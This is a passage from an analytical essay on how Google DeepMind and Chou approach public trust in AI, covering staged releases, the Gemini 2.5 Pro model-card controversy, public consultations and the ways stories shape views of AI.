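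Publishing the two papers together helped the taxonomy reach readers of the Gopher news, far fewer of whom would have heard about it if it had come out six months later. Kahn (2021), in *DeepMind debuts massive language A.I. that approaches human-level reading comprehension*, wrote that DeepMind was trying to "inoculate itself" against criticism. That may be true, but he also gave a good part of his article to the harms and quoted two of the ethics researchers.

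DeepMind also probably lost little by waiting, since it told Kahn that it had no plans to commercialise Gopher. But a company can delay a paper for worse reasons. *What DeepMind’s 6-Month Paper Embargo Tells Us About Big Tech’s AI Future*, a commentary that relies on unnamed insiders, describes a later policy of delaying DeepMind papers, reportedly including some on security flaws, to protect the company's position and reputation. Outsiders can't distinguish the two kinds of delay until the company publishes something. With Gopher, DeepMind published a long list of its own technology's faults, which is good evidence that the delay served the public.

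### Between closed and open

Chou said companies should not use the public to beta test unfinished products. She acknowledged that developers have to see people using a system before they can fix it, but said there is "a whole spectrum" between keeping a system closed and giving it to everybody. A company can start with a limited but varied group, correct what goes wrong and then let more people in. She thought ChatGPT could make a huge difference to children with dyslexia, for example, but doubted that everyone should have it right away.

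Staged release limits how many people a fault can hurt, and a system is easier to withdraw from a thousand users than from a hundred million. But it also lets the company pick the testers and decide what to tell everyone else. Chou's mother could spot ChatGPT's missing citations only because OpenAI had opened it to the public.

Bug bounties could bring in some of those outside critics. In computer security, companies pay independent hackers who find a weakness and report it responsibly, and the Pentagon has done the same. Chou wants similar rewards for people who find bias in AI systems.

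A bounty programme for bias is a good idea, but bias is harder to define than a security hole. A hacker who reaches someone's credit card details has plainly found a fault. But when Rae and colleagues measured how strongly Gopher linked occupations with men or women, changing "was" to "is" in the test sentence could change the result. A bounty programme would need to define bias in advance, and preferably let someone outside the company decide disputed cases.

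### Google's "experiments"

Google has not followed Chou's rule very well. In March 2023 it opened Bard, its competitor to ChatGPT, to people in the United States and Britain and called it an early experiment. The waiting list made this a kind of staged release, but Google dropped the list within two months. DeepMind was still a separate laboratory when Bard came out, so the launch is weak evidence about Chou's own colleagues.

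Gemini 2.5 Pro is a better test, because Google DeepMind built it. The campaign group PauseAI gives a timeline of the model's release in *Open Letter Background Information*. On 25 March 2025, Google made the model free for anyone to use, under the name "Experimental", without having published anything about its safety tests. About a week later, its head of product for Gemini said there was no model card, the document that reports a model's abilities, limits and safety tests, because the release was experimental. Google published the card on 16 April. The card did not mention outside testers until Google revised it on 28 April, and the revised version did not name them.

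Critics told Fortune (2025) that the missing card broke promises Google had made to the American government and at an international summit. In August, 60 British lawmakers took up the complaint in PauseAI UK's *Letter to Sir Demis Hassabis* (2025), which now has 63 signatories. They called the release a "breach of trust" and cited the commitments Google had signed in Seoul in 2024. They asked the company to count a model as deployed once the public can use it, set a timetable for safety reports, and say which outside bodies had tested each model and when. According to TIME, Hassabis was among the experts who had warned for years that AI could help bioterrorists, which makes the missing safety information harder to excuse.

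*British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of ‘breach of trust’* (Nolan, 2025) includes Google's reply. A spokesperson said the company was meeting its public commitments and that Gemini 2.5 had gone through rigorous checks, including by the UK AI Security Institute, a government body. Google had not answered Fortune's question about this testing in April, so the lawmakers got part of what they wanted five months after the release.

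The lawmakers overstated one detail, since the card came after 22 days, not a month. The Seoul commitments were voluntary, and the passages that PauseAI quotes set no deadline for publishing, so Google can argue that it kept to the wording. But people could use the model for three weeks without any published account of its safety tests. Calling the model "experimental" does not help Google's case, because under Chou's rule a company should finish its experiments before releasing a model to the public.

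The company has become more systematic since then. It published the separate safety report on Gemini 3 Pro in November 2025, the month it launched the model, and Google DeepMind issued version 3.1 of its safety framework in April 2026. Google DeepMind's *Model cards* page lists a card for Gemini 4 Argon, updated on 13 October 2026. Because that is the date of the latest revision, it doesn't show whether the card was ready on launch day. If the page also gave each model's release date and the date of its first card, anyone could check.

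### Questions for a model announcement

Readers can put the following questions to any company that announces a new model:

- Who can use it today? If the answer is anyone, the company has released it, whatever the label says.
- Did the safety information come out on the same day as the model?
- Which outside organisations tested it, and did they have time to finish before the launch?
- Which of the harms has someone already observed, and which does the company only anticipate?
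- What kinds of risk did the company leave out of its tests, and does it explain why?
- For which languages or groups of people does the model work less well?
- Where can a user report a fault, and will the company publish what it does about it?
- What test result would have made the company delay the launch?

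## Earning public trust through consultation, the media and stories

A company could answer all of those questions and still give the public nothing to decide. Chou wants technology to have a public mandate, by which she means that people have a say in how it enters their lives before it arrives.

### Two gaps

Chou (2024), in *Can AI help save the world?*, an interview for the investment firm Bridges Fund Management, named two priorities for DeepMind's policy work. One was to close the "knowledge gap" by helping people understand what AI can do. The other was to close the "participation gap" by bringing people who have rarely been included into discussions about how AI affects their communities.

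People can understand a technology well and still object to who controls it, or to losing a job to it. Technology companies are usually more comfortable attributing distrust of AI to a knowledge gap, because then they only need to explain more and needn't change anything else. Researchers who study science communication call this view of distrust the deficit model. Another DeepMind guest on Tech'ed Up came close to it by saying that it is hard not to be an optimist "once you understand where the technology is going". Christoff agreed that the public's gloom was partly a communications issue.

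Chou avoids the worst of this, since participation is half of her plan. Still, she said the aim was to help people understand AI "in its best form", and people deciding whether they want a technology also need to know how it fails. Elsewhere in the same interview, she did ask for real conversations about risk and about what recourse people would have when something went wrong. A company that describes AI in its best form but ignores the rest of her advice will only be advertising it.

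### Room to refuse

At the University of Pennsylvania, Chou had compared the internet to a social contract that people enter by clicking "Agree". In the Bridges interview she wanted to renegotiate that contract by asking what people want AI to do, how it should fit into daily life, and which things can happen in "computational time" rather than human time, with a person overseeing them. These questions suit a consultation because people can answer them without knowing how a model works. A nurse, for example, knows which decisions on a ward can't wait and which ones she would never leave to a machine.

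DeepMind was asking a narrower question. Chou told Tech'ed Up in 2023 that the company was hosting round tables with different industries to find out "How would you incorporate this technology?" She wished Uber had held this kind of conversation with the transport sector, and it is clearly better than ignoring people. But asking this assumes that the industry will incorporate the technology. Chou also doubted that a single policymaker would be content with "just not using it at all". She is probably right about policymakers, but people's consent doesn't mean much if they can't refuse the technology.

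A mandate could still be genuine for particular uses of AI. A country that can't keep AI out altogether can still keep it out of criminal sentencing, for example. Chou asked where AI should be applied and who should get access to it. For a consultation on those questions to provide a genuine mandate, the company or government running it would have to announce beforehand which decisions are open and publish afterwards what it did with the answers.

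Chou has also considered who could make companies behave better, drawing on the legal scholar Lawrence Lessig's idea that markets, norms and laws all shape conduct. Investors could demand accuracy and fairness from the AI companies they fund, conferences could set conditions for the papers they accept, and governments could pass laws to spread good practices. Her example was Atomico, the venture capital firm she invests with, which writes environmental, social and diversity requirements into the terms of the investments it leads. She left out Lessig's fourth force, the design of the technology itself, although DeepMind controls it more directly than the other three.

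She added that investors, executives and boards currently influence how AI enters society, and do so much faster than governments. This seems true, but it is awkward for her argument because the public elects none of them. Atomico's terms may well improve the companies it funds, but Atomico sets those terms itself.

### What the round tables changed

Google DeepMind later held round tables on equitable AI with civil society and community organisations. Two of its policy managers, Eimear Nolan and Rachel Foley, wrote up the discussions and credited Chou, among others, with editorial support.

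Some of what they heard surprised them. In parts of the world, people were more worried about losing work than about the safety of AI. There was a great deal of hope and excitement among groups that people debating AI in richer countries tend to see as likely to miss out. And some people had good reasons for wanting to keep their data out of AI systems. This complicates Chou's remedy for bias, which is to fill the gaps in the data, because a company can't tell without asking whether a community is missing from a dataset because nobody bothered to include it or because its members would rather stay out.

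It is harder to say what the company did differently as a result. Nolan and Foley called the round tables the beginning of a process. They promised more conversations, working groups on definitions and standards, and support for new initiatives, and said some participants were exploring collaborations. In their conclusion, they name no product, policy or launch that Google DeepMind altered because of what people told it. That is forgivable in a first round, but Chou describes public affairs as a two-way street, and the best evidence that the public influences the company would be a decision it changed in response to what people said.

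DeepMind has also paid for consultation run by other organisations. According to DeepMind's *We want AI to benefit the world*, it supported the Royal Society, Britain's national academy of sciences, and the RSA, a British charity, in holding public discussions and citizens' juries on AI. A citizens' jury is a small group of ordinary people, usually picked to resemble the wider population, who hear from experts, question them, debate among themselves and make recommendations. An outside host makes it easier for participants to criticise the company, but doesn't oblige the company to act on what they recommend.

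### The comparison with biotechnology

According to the Existential Hope Podcast's summary of its 2026 interview with Chou, she warns that AI companies are about to repeat a public engagement mistake that the biotech industry has already made. The summary, which is in the podcast's own wording, doesn't identify the mistake. It also describes the technology industry as never having been good at talking to the people it builds for.

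The missing detail matters a lot because it affects how AI companies should budget and hire. If biotech companies explained too little, AI companies should explain more. If biotech companies explained plenty but consulted people only after making all the important decisions, more explanation would waste money.

Biologists have considered when to involve the public. The University of Cambridge's *engineering biology and public navigating engagement and trust* quotes the biologist David Baltimore, who acknowledged that scientists could not settle such an issue "in splendid isolation from the rest of the world". Half a century later, Cambridge advises involving citizens at the earliest stages of innovation. It considers asking whether they would be comfortable with a finished use of engineering biology superficial.

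This supports Chou's view that consultation should come early, but it also sets a higher standard than DeepMind's round tables with industry, where the question "How would you incorporate this technology?" is about something that already exists. Before training a model, an AI laboratory that applied Cambridge's advice would ask people which problems it should work on and whose data it may use. Chou's favourite project could have passed this test easily, because few people would have objected to predicting the shapes of proteins.

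### What opinion polls can't measure

Polls usually find that more Americans are worried about AI than excited about it. This doesn't show that public engagement has failed, or that the industry needs much more of it. Hardly any of the respondents can have attended a round table or sat on a citizens' jury, so the polls don't measure how taking part affects people. Attitudes also respond to layoffs, scandals and new products, which happen whether or not a company consults anybody. And a person who thinks AI is moving too fast may still trust one laboratory more than another.

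To find out whether engagement builds trust, researchers would have to survey people before and after they take part, along with a similar group who don't. They would need to choose both groups at random from people willing to attend, because people who volunteer for an event about AI differ from those who don't. They should also survey both groups again some months later, because the effect of a pleasant day with experts can fade.

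The survey of a Harvard audience described earlier measured beliefs before and after the discussion, but it had no comparison group and measured beliefs about danger rather than trust. Respondents left more worried than they arrived. Serious public discussion can therefore raise people's fears, and a company that runs honest consultations has to accept that it may lose support. Chou talks about technology that "earns and retains" trust. If trust has to be earned, a consultation may have worked as it should even when people learn more about a company's product and trust it less.

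### Unions and newspapers

Round tables partly substitute for older institutions such as unions. Chou told Christoff that the decline of unions was "a big deal", because unions, especially in Europe, were where people used to work out how a new technology would enter the workplace. She said the American media had changed as an institution too. She asked "where are the public spaces" for these conversations, and thought somebody needed to rebuild them.

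This is one of her better observations, and an unusual one for a technology executive, since people in the industry more often complain about what the media say. In the Tech'ed Up episode with Chou's colleague, Christoff remarked that job losses and the destruction of humankind get the coverage because fear sells. Chou was concerned with the loss of newspapers as a place where people who disagree can read each other, which better headlines about AI wouldn't restore.

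But a union can do more than host a conversation, because its members can refuse to work. Later in 2023, Hollywood's screenwriters went on strike and won limits on how studios may use AI, which no round table could have given them. A company that invites people to talk chooses the guests and the topic, and it can carry on as before whatever they say. Chou also left out her employer's part in the decline she regrets. Much of the advertising that used to pay for newspapers now goes to Google and other online platforms, so Google is partly responsible.

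She also blamed politicians. In the Bridges interview, she said that few leaders offer a vision of the future or help people discuss one, which makes it hard for technology companies to know what role to play. She is partly right, but companies have kept releasing products, and each release decides a little of what that future will be without the discussion that politicians were supposed to lead.

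### A blurry JPEG

When Christoff mentioned that the presenter of DeepMind's podcast had called a chatbot a "clever parrot", Chou preferred a comparison from her favourite article on the subject, by the science fiction writer Ted Chiang. He argued in the New Yorker in February 2023 that ChatGPT is a blurry JPEG of the web.

A JPEG is an image file that saves space by throwing away detail. Chiang began with a photocopier at a German construction company that copied a house's floor plan but printed the same area for three rooms of different sizes. To save memory, the machine had treated the three similar labels as identical and stored only one. The copy looked sharp, so the mistake was easy to miss. Chiang suggested that a language model compresses the text of the web in a comparable way, keeping the gist but losing the exact words. When someone asks for a lost detail, the model fills the gap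 with something plausible.

A communicator would admire this because Chiang uses an object readers know to explain a fault they are likely to meet, much as Chou does with DNA. He also gives them a practical reason to check a chatbot's answers, which was Chou's mother's worry. He was writing about a competitor's product, but the comparison applied just as well to DeepMind's language models of the time.

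Chiang's comparison of a chatbot to a blurred copy of the web has aged, though. Elsewhere on The Existential Hope Podcast, Ant Rowstron describes how ARIA, a British government research agency, funded twelve teams to build AI systems that form hypotheses, design experiments and carry them out without continuous human help. The comparison doesn't describe a system well if it produces results nobody put into it. It still explains why a chatbot invents a reference, but a speaker who uses it today should say that it explains only that.

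### Who tells the story

Chou is also interested in who gets to tell stories. The Obsidian Collection fills gaps in the data and lets black communities describe their own history. Chou called this "incredibly unsexy work" and said technology companies tend to avoid it because it is hard to scale quickly. She also raised the question of who gets paid, but didn't answer it. The answer determines whether the community is a partner or a supplier of free data.

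AI-generated images have the same problem. Chou once searched an index of them for three famous women. The results for Scarlett Johansson were fairly accurate. Chou described those for the tennis player Serena Williams as "fairly brutalist depictions of a black woman", and a search for the actor Gemma Chan brought up fetish images. Chou blamed this on who builds the systems and who labels the data. Three searches prove little about image generators in general, but they would probably persuade a lay audience faster than a table of error rates.

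Her more hopeful idea is "collective imagination", meaning that people should picture the society they want before asking what technology could do for it. DeepMind tried this with Central Saint Martins, a London design school, by asking what a future robot should look like. Eight of the ten designs were about the environment and sustainability. Ten designs from an art school can't represent the public's views, but the exercise let people outside the company say what they wanted a robot for, which most publicity about robots doesn't do.

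Other people want to change the stories themselves. Peter Diamandis, who founded the XPRIZE Foundation, told The Existential Hope Podcast that almost every story about AI is dystopian, and he has launched a $3.5 million competition for optimistic science fiction. He points out that fiction has shaped inventions from the submarine to the smartphone. This is evidence that stories inspire inventors, but not that cheerful films would make the public trust AI companies, or that the public should. Accepting only optimistic futures also means deciding in advance what people should imagine, whereas the students at Central Saint Martins could have designed something bleak.

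DeepMind also tells its own stories through a podcast. Google DeepMind quotes Demis Hassabis as hoping that it gives listeners a better understanding of AI and a feeling for "just how exhilarating an endeavour it is". Understanding and exhilaration can go together, and a presenter who calls a chatbot a clever parrot is not simply promoting the company. But Christoff picked up the idea of enzymes eating the ocean's microplastics from a guest on the podcast, and she passed it on to her own listeners as "genius".
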